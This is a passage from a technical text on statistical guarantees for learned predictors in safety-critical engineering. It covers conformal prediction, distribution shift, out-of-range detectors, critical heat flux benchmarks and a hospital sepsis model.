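This works because, if the new case is no different in kind from the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The interval contains the true value if that rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. (Tied scores can only raise this probability.) The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works or how accurate it is, although a poor predictor gets a wide interval.

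The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this as their joint probability distribution staying the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but if the season affects the error, a landing in January is not exchangeable with landings recorded in summer.

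The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, whereas a 95/95 limit concerns the one set she did draw. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) shows that she can get either guarantee from the same ranked scores by choosing a different rank.

| | Split conformal prediction at 95% | 95/95 limit |
|---|---|---|
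| Fewest calibration cases needed | 19 | 59 |
| Margin with 99 cases | 95th smallest score | 98th smallest score |
| Average coverage over many calibration sets of 99 | 95% | 98% |
| Chance that the set of 99 gives coverage below 95% | 44% | 4% |

If the margin is set at the 95th smallest score, about 1 calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 91%. An airline would use the same margin for years, so an unlucky calibration set would affect every flight. A certifier should therefore ask for a 95/95 limit, or a stricter one of the same kind, rather than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

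### When the failures fall in one group

A more serious weakness is that both guarantees, like the proven bound for the braking-distance network, hold only on average over all cases, so the failures can be concentrated in one subgroup. If 5% of all cases exceed the bound, and all of them are in a subgroup that makes up 10% of cases, half of the cases in that subgroup exceed it.

The developer might therefore want 95% coverage at every possible input. Barber and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that no method can achieve this in any meaningful sense without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never matches a calibration input exactly. The true values could behave quite differently in a tiny region around the new input that contains no calibration data. To guarantee 95% coverage there, a method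 cannot exclude any value, so its interval must be infinitely wide.

Assuming smoothness avoids this result, because nearby cases then provide information about the new one. But coverage would reach its target only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the certificate would depend on an assumption that the data may be unable to confirm.

A developer could instead guarantee 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases by lowering the overall share of failures to 0.5%. Even if all the failures fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. The conformal method needs at least 199 calibration cases to do this, and if errors are normally distributed, the one-sided margin grows from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in general if the subgroups can be of any kind.

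If she can name the subgroups in advance, she can do better by calculating a separate margin for each, so that the other groups keep their smaller margins. But a 95/95 limit requires 59 calibration cases in each group. If a group makes up 1% of cases, she has to collect about 5,900 random cases to get 59 from it. Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 groups, which together require about 60,000 cases even if the cases are evenly spread.

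Fan and colleagues split the range into regions, which can also serve as groups, each with its own conformal bound. But the guarantee in each region is still an average over that region, and the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Margins that vary with the input

Another remedy is a margin that changes from case to case. The developer trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error, and divides each calibration error by this prediction before ranking the results. If the chosen result is 2.1, the margin for a new case is 2.1 times the error predicted for that case. The overall guarantee is the same, but the margin is wider where the second model predicts larger errors.

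In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) compared constant and input-dependent margins for predictions of critical heat flux. They used 22,872 measurements from evenly heated tubes, published by the NRC, and trained a neural network with five inputs. Its typical error was about 10%, compared with 36% for a widely used look-up table on the benchmark data.

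They held back 300 calibration cases, aimed for 95% coverage, and also trained networks that estimate their own uncertainty without a separate calibration step.

| Method | Average margin on each side, relative to the prediction | Coverage on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal margin | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Input-dependent conformal margin | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Network that estimates its own uncertainty | 20.8% | 97.2% |
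| The same, with a Bayesian network | 17.5% | 95.6% |

A constant margin does not need to adapt to different conditions to reach 95% coverage on average, although Cazzola and colleagues attribute its low coverage to its inability to adapt. With 300 calibration cases and about 2,290 test cases, chance gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Both conformal results are within 2 points of the target, so they don't show that one method covers more cases than the other. The team also ran 10,000 trials, each with 100 randomly chosen calibration cases, and the coverage varied from trial to trial as expected from the theory.

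The clearer benefit of the input-dependent margin is that it was smaller than the constant margin, by about a quarter on average, as a fraction of the prediction. The constant margin was 302 kilowatts per square metre, which is 60% of a predicted heat flux of 500 but only 3% of one of 10,000.

The networks that estimate their own uncertainty had even smaller margins, but their coverage on new cases is not guaranteed. The team discarded versions whose coverage fell below 95%, so the figures in the last two rows partly reflect this selection.

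The input-dependent margin was widest where the water was changing from one boiling mechanism to another, sometimes exceeding 100% of the prediction. Engineers would expect larger errors there, so the second model had learned something real about the physics. However, Cazzola and colleagues report only the margins' widths in these conditions, not their coverage, so a certifier could not tell from the results whether the wider margin was wide enough.

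### Guarding only against unsafe errors

Cazzola and colleagues placed a margin on both sides of the prediction, although only one side matters for safety. A developer can guard against only the unsafe errors by changing the score. For critical heat flux, a prediction that is too high is dangerous, so the developer uses the signed difference, predicted minus measured value, as the score. She then subtracts the 95th smallest of 99 such scores from each new prediction. The corrected prediction has a 95% probability of being at or below the true value.

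For some functions she can do much better and prove that the predictor errs on the safe side at every point in the range. The method of Gauffriau and colleagues requires a function that never falls when any input rises. It extends the argument that the stopping distance from 62 metres per second must lie between the distances from 60 and 65:

1. Divide the range into boxes, and call the corner where every input is lowest the bottom corner and the one where every input is highest the top corner.
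2. Calculate the true function at the top corner of each box.
3. Train a network that can never fall when an input rises, and require its output at each bottom corner to be at least the true value at the top corner of the same box.
4. Check that the trained network meets this requirement for every box.

For any input inside a box, the following then holds:

network at the input ≥ network at the bottom corner ≥ true value at the top corner ≥ true value at the input

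The guarantee is a proof, with no element of probability, that the predictor does not fail on any input in the range, including untested inputs. So there can be no subgroup within the range where failures are concentrated.

The excess depends on the size of the boxes. If an aircraft stops in *v*²/4 metres and the boxes are 1 metre per second wide, the network's output at 60 metres per second must be at least the true stopping distance at 61 metres per second. That is 930 metres, 30 more than the aircraft needs. Smaller boxes reduce the excess, but six inputs with 20 steps each already give 64 million boxes. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore split a box only if the function changes a lot inside it. In an example with two inputs, this reduced the number of boxes from 22,500 to between 3,315 and 14,898, depending on the tolerance they chose.

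Braking distance is one suggested application, but the method was tested on the six-input aircraft function. The typical error was 309.3 units, compared with 302.6 for the network with a plain margin of 300, so the proof reduced accuracy very little. When the method had only a fixed set of examples and could not calculate the function at new points, the error rose to 445.7.

The method suits few predictors, because the developer has to know whether increasing each input raises or lowers the output, and needs exact values of the function, which physical measurements do not provide. As with the braking-distance network, the guarantee does not cover errors in the function that the network replaces.

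### Classifiers

A classifier outputs a category, such as a diagnosis, so a developer cannot add a numeric margin such as 12 metres to it. She can instead use the calibration data to set a threshold, produce a set of possible answers, or decide when the system should give no answer.

Thresholds work well if there are two classes and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a predictor gives each chemical a toxicity score, and the developer has 99 calibration chemicals known to be toxic. She treats a new chemical as harmless only if it scores below the fifth lowest of their scores. A new toxic chemical that is exchangeable with these 99 then has at most a 5% chance of passing as harmless. This guarantee holds for toxic chemicals as a group, so it remains valid even if they are rare. However, the threshold may flag many harmless chemicals as toxic.

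With more classes, conformal prediction produces a set of answers. Angelopoulos and Bates use a classifier that assigns a probability to each class, and they score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability assigned to its correct class. If the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives a patient's pneumonia 0.70, heart failure 0.20 and a blood clot 0.06, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The correct diagnosis will be in the set for 95% of patients on average, but this patient's set misses it if the patient has a blood clot.

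Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They describe an alternative that adds classes from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. This gives larger sets in hard cases, though the guarantee still holds only on average.

A developer might accept the output when the set contains one answer and pass all other cases to a doctor. The 95% guarantee does not apply to the accepted cases alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single answer and 40 of those answers are wrong, while the other 400 get several answers and 10 of those sets omit the correct one. Overall coverage is 95%, but the error rate among the single answers is 6.7%.

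A certifier should measure the error rate on the accepted cases. If she fixes a confidence threshold in advance and finds no errors in 299 accepted calibration cases, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future accepted cases will be wrong. If she tries several thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best, she has to correct for the number she tried.

### Safety factors in structural engineering

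Structural engineers also fit formulas to tests, for example to predict the load at which a column buckles. Annex D of the European standard EN 1990 describes how to derive a safety factor from such tests. Unlike the methods above, it starts from a target for the reliability of the finished structure:

1. Compare the measured strength in each test with the formula's prediction.
2. Multiply the formula by a constant so that it is right on average.
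3. Calculate how much the remaining errors vary.
4. Add the variation in strength that comes from differences in materials and dimensions.
5. Reduce the predicted strength until the chance that the real strength is lower meets the target.

For ordinary buildings, the target corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. A failure usually involves both low strength and high load, so the standard divides the target between them. The real strength may fall below the design strength with a probability of about 1.2 in 1,000. If there are many tests, the calculation is

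design strength = corrected prediction × exp(−3.04*Q* − *Q*²/2), where *Q* = √ln(1 + *V*²)

and *V* is the total variation as a share of the mean. With a variation of 10%, the design strength is 73% of the prediction, a safety factor of 1.36. With 20%, it is 54%, and the safety factor is 1.86. A more accurate formula therefore lets engineers use less material for the same calculated reliability.

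The calculation assumes that the logarithm of strength is normally distributed. Without this assumption, an engineer would need about 2,500 tests, by Wilks's formula, to support a limit of 1.2 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Most test campaigns are much smaller, so the stated reliability depends heavily on an assumption about strengths lower than any measured.

The five steps do not require the formula to be simple. *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs predicted by machine learning models* (Degtyarev and Hicks, 2023) applied this kind of calibration to learned formulas for the strength of the steel studs that join concrete slabs to steel beams.

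Learned formulas need more care in steps 3 and 4. The errors in step 3 should come from separate calibration data. Step 4 often uses the formula's slope to calculate how variations in the inputs affect the strength. Some learned formulas consist of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, so their output changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. An engineer who used that slope would conclude that variations in the steel have no effect. She should instead vary the inputs at random and see how the output changes.

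### What survives a limited shift

All the statistical guarantees above require the cases in use to resemble the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how a developer who knows how the two differ can correct for it. The method weights each calibration case by how common its inputs are in use divided by how common they are in the calibration data. The developer then sets the margin to cover the required share of the total weight instead of the required number of cases.

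Suppose 10% of calibration landings are on icy runways, and half of those exceed the bound but no others do, so the overall rate is 5%. If 20% of landings in service are icy, 10% of all landings will exceed the bound. Weighting the calibration landings to match service counts each icy landing as 2 and each of the others as 0.89. The developer must then raise the bound until only a quarter of icy landings exceed it, which restores the 5% rate.

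The new case also has a weight. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, because its inputs are much more common in use than in the calibration data, the margin becomes infinite. The method also requires the relation between inputs and errors to stay the same, so it would not correct for brake wear unless wear is one of the inputs.

Often the developer does not know how the conditions will change, but is willing to assume a limit on the size of the change. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, calculate the worst performance that any shift within such a limit could cause. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, *H*, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For a predictor that fails with probability *p* on the calibration distribution, the bound for small shifts is

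worst failure rate = *p* + *s*²(1 − 2*p*) + 2*cs*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *c* = 1 − *H*² and *s*² = 1 − *c*²

If icy landings rise from 5% to 12.9% of all landings and nothing else changes, the Hellinger distance is 0.1. If the predictor fails on all icy landings and no others, its failure rate also rises from 5% to 12.9%, which is the worst case in the formula.

| Failure rate before the shift | Worst rate at *H* = 0.01 | Worst rate at *H* = 0.1 |
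|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 | 2.3% |

The second row is discouraging for safety-critical use. A shift that less than triples a failure rate of 5% could multiply a rate of 1 in 10,000 by more than 200, because a small change in conditions can make a very rare failure common. The bound doesn't depend on the predictor's internals, so it applies to black boxes of any size, but a certificate for very low failure rates would hold only under very small shifts.

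*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) also relaxes the requirement. It proves that conformal coverage falls short of its target by at most the sum of a few error terms, which reflect how far the calibration and test scores depart from the distribution they should represent. If these terms add up to 4 percentage points, a 95% target still guarantees 91% coverage.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates a small change in every case from a large change in a few. Suppose the developer assumes that the error grows by at most 3 metres in all but at most 2% of landings, where it may change in any way. The developer can then keep 95% coverage by choosing the margin for 97% and adding 3 metres. A certifier can easily check this calculation, but would also want to know why the developer chose 3 metres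 and 2%, which the calibration data cannot show.

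## What happens to inputs outside the range?

A safety margin covers inputs that resemble the calibration data. Outside the validity range, an engineer has no measured errors to base a margin on. She can still learn how large extrapolation errors tend to be by training predictors on one range and testing them on another, as nuclear engineers have done for critical heat flux.

### A benchmark with measurements beyond the data

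The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs the benchmark, and *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) sets out its rules. Participants trained their models on 24,579 public measurements from 59 sources, covering 60 years of experiments on evenly heated vertical tubes. The organisers then sent participants the inputs for further cases but withheld the measured heat flux.

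They also withheld the water's inlet temperature, because anyone who knew it could have calculated the answer. All the heat that enters a tube goes into the water, so

heat flux = *G* × *D* × Δ*h* / (4*L*)

where *G* is the flow of water per unit area, *D* is the tube's diameter, *L* is its heated length, and Δ*h* is the energy that each kilogram gains between inlet and outlet. The participants already had the outlet conditions, so the inlet temperature would have given them Δ*h*.

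About 250 of these 560 blind cases lay outside the public data. In 219 of them, the tube was wider than the public data's maximum of 16 millimetres, and some tubes measured 37.5 millimetres. In another 34, the flow exceeded 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second and went as high as 18,580. To measure how far outside each case was, the organisers added it to the convex hull of the public data and calculated how much the hull's volume grew, which is zero for a case inside the hull. They then took the fifth root of the increase, because with five inputs, volume grows with the fifth power of length.

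*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions, including the NRC. About two thirds of the models were neural networks, and most of the others combined many decision trees. The organisers compared the models with the look-up table that engineers have used since 2006.

| Cases | Error of the best models, relative to the table's |
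|---|---|
| Public data | A fifth to a third |
| Blind cases inside the range | A third to a half |
| Blind cases in wider tubes | About half |
| Blind cases with faster flow | No comparison possible |

The first row makes the models look better than they are, because it includes cases they were trained on. The third row doesn't show that the errors were small, because a model can have half the table's error and still be inaccurate where the table itself does badly. The organisers reported that accuracy fell significantly outside the range. All these ratios are for the best models, not typical ones. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* schedules the full results for the end of 2026.

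One participating university has published exact errors for its own models, but only inside the range. Ahmed, Gatti and Zio (2025), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks*, held back 20% of the public data for testing and found an average error of 10.1% for a neural network and 22.3% for the table. They also trained networks to agree with both the data and an older formula, which changed the average error by less than 0.2 percentage points. Physical knowledge might help more outside the range of the data, but a test on cases from the same database can't show whether it does.

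In the benchmark, the neural networks lost the most accuracy in wide tubes, and the tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better. This is probably because tree-based models typically predict a constant value beyond their last data point, while a network continues some trend, which may be wrong. But a constant prediction can be consistently unsafe. Suppose the true critical heat flux falls from 2,000 kilowatts per square metre in a 16-millimetre tube to 1,600 in a 30-millimetre one. A model that still predicts 2,000 is 25% too high, and it will be too high in every wide tube.

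The organisers also asked each participant to vary one input at a time. Most models agreed fairly well where there were measurements but disagreed widely where there were none, even at points inside the declared limits on every input. Some models gave the same output whatever the pressure or flow, which an average error would not have revealed.

### An input that predicts without causing

Nearly every model used the tube's heated length as an input. The organisers had warned that although heated length correlates with critical heat flux in these data, the relation has no reasonable physical justification for long tubes. They advised participants to look for a more relevant quantity.

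The heat balance may explain the correlation. Suppose water flows through a tube 10 millimetres wide at 2,000 kilograms per square metre per second, and each kilogram gains 1,000 kilojoules. The heat flux must then be 2,500 kilowatts per square metre if the tube is 2 metres long, and 1,250 if it is 4 metres long. A model that is given the length can therefore work out part of the answer by arithmetic, as long as the experiments had similar inlet conditions.

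This shortcut is valid in any evenly heated tube, so testing on held-out tube data will never reveal it. In a fuel bundle, water also moves sideways between the channels, so the heat entering one channel does not determine the conditions at its top. Engineers therefore had reason to expect that models that use heated length as an input would do worse in bundles than models that don't.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

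*Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) applied models trained only on tubes to 4,863 tests of square bundles with 9 to 25 rods. A computer code supplied the local flow conditions in each bundle. Some of the models were plain networks. Others, which I'll call corrected tables, used a network that had learned the look-up table's errors to correct the table's answer.

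| Model | Median error in tubes | Median error in bundles | Bundle cases with an error above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Network without heated length | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Network with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
| Corrected table without heated length | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Corrected table with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |

The model that was most accurate in tubes had more than four times as much error in bundles, where it did worse than the other three learned models in the table. A certifier who chose by held-out error would have picked this model. A margin set on tube data would also have been far too small, since only about 6% of the model's errors in tubes exceeded 25%.

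Including heated length as an input made the corrected table worse in bundles but made the plain network slightly better. The models that used it did no worse in unevenly heated bundles, where Furlong and colleagues had thought it might do the most harm, than in evenly heated ones. Using an input with no causal role is a reason to suspect a model, but here it didn't predict which model would fail.

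Some of the bundle error comes from the flow code. In one example, changing the assumed amount of mixing between channels altered the predicted safety ratio by more than 45%. The learned models mostly outperformed the older methods in the comparison, but those methods were general-purpose. NRC staff have usually insisted on tests with the same spacer grids as the reactor, and a formula fitted to such tests would be harder to outperform.

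All the methods tended to predict too low a critical heat flux in bundles, which is the safe direction. An earlier pilot on eight tests of a 25-rod bundle, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, shows that better accuracy can remove this protection. The look-up table was too low in all eight tests, by 21% on average. The corrected table was off by only about 6% on average, but it was too high in six of the eight, once by 13.5%. (The pilot's headline error of 1.3% is smaller because high and low errors cancel.)

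The benchmark's second phase will test transfer more systematically. It starts with ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, for which *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025) supplies measurements, and later moves on to bundles. The first submissions are due in September 2027.

### How out-of-range detectors work

An out-of-range detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. There are five common ways to calculate the score:

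| Score | What the detector calculates | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the input is from the nearest training cases | The inputs omit the thing that changed |
| Density | How many training cases lie nearby | There are too many inputs to fill with data |
| Disagreement | How much several separately trained predictors differ | They all make the same mistake |
| Confidence | How strongly a classifier favours its top answer | The classifier is confidently wrong |
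| Consistency | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | The output is wrong but stable |

Disagreement between predictors can reveal a problem without showing how large the error is. In the stopping-distance example, suppose the engineer fits one straight line to her three slowest measurements and another to her three fastest. At 60 metres per second, both lines give 898 metres. At 90, one gives 1,723 metres and the other 1,873, and she can tell from the 150-metre gap that something is wrong. But the aircraft needs 2,025 metres, more than either line predicts, so she can't treat the higher prediction as a safe upper limit.

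A classifier's confidence can rise as an input becomes stranger. Many classifiers calculate a score for each class and turn the differences between scores into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 1 and 3, the second gets a probability of 88%. If an unfamiliar input doubles both scores, to 2 and 6, that probability rises to 98%, although the classifier has learned nothing more about such inputs.

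A consistency check works best near a boundary between two answers, where a little noise in the input changes the output. It would not have flagged the straight line's prediction at 90 metres per second, because a small change in speed changes that prediction only slightly. A tree-based model that gives a constant answer beyond its training data would look perfectly consistent.

A developer can combine the scores by training a second classifier to predict from them whether the first predictor is wrong. This may catch errors that each score alone would miss. But the second classifier is also a learned predictor with its own validity range, and it learns only from the kinds of error in its training examples.

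### Measuring a detector

A detector can miss an input that is outside the range or raise a false alarm about one that is inside. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one figure, the chance that a random outside input gets a more suspicious score than a random inside one. A certifier needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold the system will use.

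Anyone using a detector for out-of-range inputs also needs to know how common those inputs are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are outside the range, and the detector misses 20% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the inputs inside the range. It catches 80, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven is correct, and people who learn this may start to ignore the alarms.

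The bundle study allows a direct comparison of three simple checks. The researchers calculated how many bundle cases would pass as tubes, using the models' inputs with and without heated length.

| Check | Bundle cases accepted, without heated length | Bundle cases accepted, with heated length |
|---|---|---|
| Every input within the tube data's limits | 67% | 67% |
| Inside the convex hull of the tube data | 49% | 36% |
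| Closer to a tube measurement than 99% of tube measurements are to each other | Less than half | Less than half |

If the certificate covers only tubes, a check should reject every bundle case, and the first check misses two thirds of them. The third check's results follow from the distances that Furlong and colleagues report. With inputs measured in standard deviations and heated length left out, 99% of tube measurements have a neighbour within 0.22, while half of the bundle cases are at least 0.69 from the nearest tube measurement. A limit of 0.22 would therefore reject more than half of the bundle cases and wrongly reject about 1% of tube measurements.

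Stricter checks can reject too many valid inputs. For example, Christensen and colleagues' density method excluded about half of the valid test points for the collision-avoidance networks.

Checking whether an input is outside the range is also only an indirect way to check whether the margin covers the error. The best corrected table was within 25% of the measured value in 71% of bundle cases, so if the margin were 25%, a detector that rejected every bundle would reject many usable predictions. A developer should therefore also count the accepted predictions whose errors exceed the margin. Furlong and colleagues break down the errors by bundle size, heating pattern and operating conditions, but not by distance from the tube data, so their results don't show whether the distance check would pick out the worst predictions.

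### What no detector can guarantee

A tube's diameter is its width. For a bundle, engineers calculate an equivalent diameter from the shape of the channel between the rods. A tube and a bundle can therefore have the same listed diameter, and a detector that receives only that number can't distinguish between them.

This sets a limit on every detector, however well it is trained. Suppose 30% of the bundle cases have inputs that occur just as often among tubes. If the detector accepts all of these inputs, it misses 30% of the bundles. If it rejects them all, it raises false alarms on 30% of the tubes. If it accepts a third of them, it misses 10% of the bundles and raises false alarms on 20% of the tubes. In each case the two rates add up to at least 30%. A developer can lower this limit only by giving the detector another input, such as the type of channel.

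Even without such overlap, she can't measure the miss rate for a kind of input she has never collected. If a camera system's detector catches all of 299 independent foggy images, she can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of images with similar fog, but that result doesn't limit its miss rate for smoke. Calibration data all come from inside the range, so she can use them to estimate the detector's false alarm rate but not its miss rate.

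She can't avoid this by making the detector reject everything new, because then it would reject every useful input too. A usable detector has to accept some untested inputs, and the data alone can't rule out that the predictor fails on some of them. Any claim about the miss rate therefore needs an assumption about which outside inputs will occur, or about how the predictor's error changes between tested points.

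### Four responses to an alarm

The certificate has to specify what happens after a detector raises an alarm. The line fitted to stopping distances has a margin of 12.5 metres. If an aircraft is about to land at 80 metres per second, the line plus the margin gives 1,525 metres, but the aircraft needs 1,600 metres to stop.

| Response | What the crew gets | Where regulators accept something similar |
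|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No estimate | NRC staff accept codes that stop with an error, and the OECD's framework for chemicals normally disregards the prediction |
| Hand over to a fallback | An estimate from a simpler method | The ICH sends uncovered impurities to an expert, and EASA allows a switch to a conventional backup |
| Warn and continue | 1,525 metres and a warning | NRC staff also accept codes that report an error and finish the run |
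| Enlarge the margin | A longer distance | NRC reviewers allow extra margin in sparse regions inside the declared limits |

Refusal works only when people can wait, so during a landing the crew needs a fallback that is ready in time.

A warning is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. An analyst can rerun a simulation, but a crew that sees an estimated stopping distance of 1,525 metres and a warning doesn't know whether the true distance is 1,530 metres or 2,000. If it is 1,600 metres and the runway is 1,580 metres long, the aircraft would run 20 metres off the end, even though the estimate suggests that it will stop in time.

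The NRC staff's framework allows an enlarged margin only inside the declared limits. Using one outside them would keep the predictor in use and still give the crew a number to act on, but the developer would have to show how quickly the margin must grow as inputs move further outside.

### A margin that grows with distance

She can calculate this if she knows how fast the true quantity and the prediction can change. Suppose the true quantity changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance from the edge of the range, and the prediction by at most *M*. At a distance *r* beyond the edge,

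error ≤ error at the edge + (*K* + *M*) × *r*

The engineer can get *M* from the predictor. Her fitted line rises by 30 metres for each extra metre per second, so *M* is 30. To get *K*, she needs to know how strongly the brakes slow the aircraft. If they always slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared, each extra metre per second adds at most *v*/2 metres to the stopping distance. Up to 90 metres per second, that is at most 45 metres, so *K* is 45.

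At 90 metres per second, which is 20 metres per second beyond the edge of her data, the margin grows from 12.5 to 1,512.5 metres. The corrected estimate is 3,325 metres, but the aircraft needs only 2,025. The estimate is safe but too large to be of much use, because the formula covers the case where the prediction falls while the true distance rises.

She can do better because she doesn't have to guess how the prediction changes. She knows that the aircraft needed 1,225 metres from 70 metres per second, and that the distance can grow by at most 45 metres for each extra metre per second:

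distance from 90 ≤ 1,225 + 45 × 20 = 2,125 metres

This limit is only 100 metres too long, but it would be the same for any predictor, because it depends on the last measurement and on what the engineer knows about braking. To make the predictor useful outside the range, she would need a separate reason to believe that its error grows slowly there.

Estimating *K* from the calibration data instead may be unreliable. It would give 33.75 metres for each extra metre per second, the steepest rise between neighbouring measurements, which occurs between 65 and 70 metres per second.

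| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Line with fixed margin (m) | Limit using the steepest measured rise (m) | Limit using known braking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 1,525 | 1,562.5 | 1,675 |
| 90 | 2,025 | 1,825 | 1,900 | 2,125 |

The limit based on the data is too short as soon as the aircraft exceeds 70 metres per second, because the distance keeps rising more steeply. More measurements between 50 and 70 would not solve this, because they could bring the estimated rate of increase only up to 35, its true value at 70, and she needs 45 at 90.

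The data also can't confirm that the known limit is right. Suppose the brakes overheat above 75 metres per second and slow the aircraft by only 1 metre per second squared until it drops below that speed. Landings from 50 to 70 metres per second would be unaffected, so all five measurements would be the same. From 90, the aircraft would need 2,644 metres, 519 more than the limit of 2,125. Only someone who knew about the brakes or tested them at higher speed could have found the mistake.

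The engineer needs a limit for each input, and some inputs have no useful limit. For example, stopping distance may increase abruptly when a runway changes from dry to icy. A change in an unmeasured condition, such as the design of a spacer grid, doesn't increase the calculated distance from the data, so the margin doesn't grow.

Even a correct limit on how fast the true value can change may give a useless answer a short distance outside the validity range. Suppose physicists could show that critical heat flux falls by at most 100 kilowatts per square metre for each extra millimetre of tube diameter. If the safe value were 2,000 at 16 millimetres, it would be 600 at 30 millimetres and zero at 36, so the widest tubes in the benchmark would get no usable value. There is no complete theory of the transition from which to derive even that limit, so an engineer who needs predictions for wide tubes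 would do better to test some and then extend the validity range to cover them.

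## Does the certificate stay valid after deployment?

An out-of-range detector can flag unusual inputs, but it can't detect when familiar inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Nuclear engineers rarely have this problem, because the physics of boiling stays the same after they approve a formula. But in a hospital, the patients, equipment and treatments change, and doctors act on the predictions. Many hospitals already use learned predictors, and researchers have checked how some of them perform in use.

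### A sepsis predictor in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019 and that sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

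As with the pneumonia network, researchers measured how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing would score 50%. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the developer's figure at 76 to 83% and the researchers' at 63%. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 of them with sepsis, it would catch about 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

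The gap doesn't prove that the model got worse after its release. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model may always have been less accurate at predicting what doctors meant by sepsis. The first of the OECD's principles for chemical models guards against this mismatch by requiring a defined endpoint.

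Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the original model gave figures from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with the same coefficients everywhere, and the second as a combination of many decision trees trained on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82 to 92% of the time, compared with 65 to 84% for the old one, and did better at every site.

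| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Correct rankings | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 90% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

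To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Each hospital therefore has to set the threshold from its own calibration data.

The last column shows the drawback of a validity range. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time without one. If we count these patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60%. A certifier should therefore check how many cases fall outside the range as well as how accurate the predictor is inside it.

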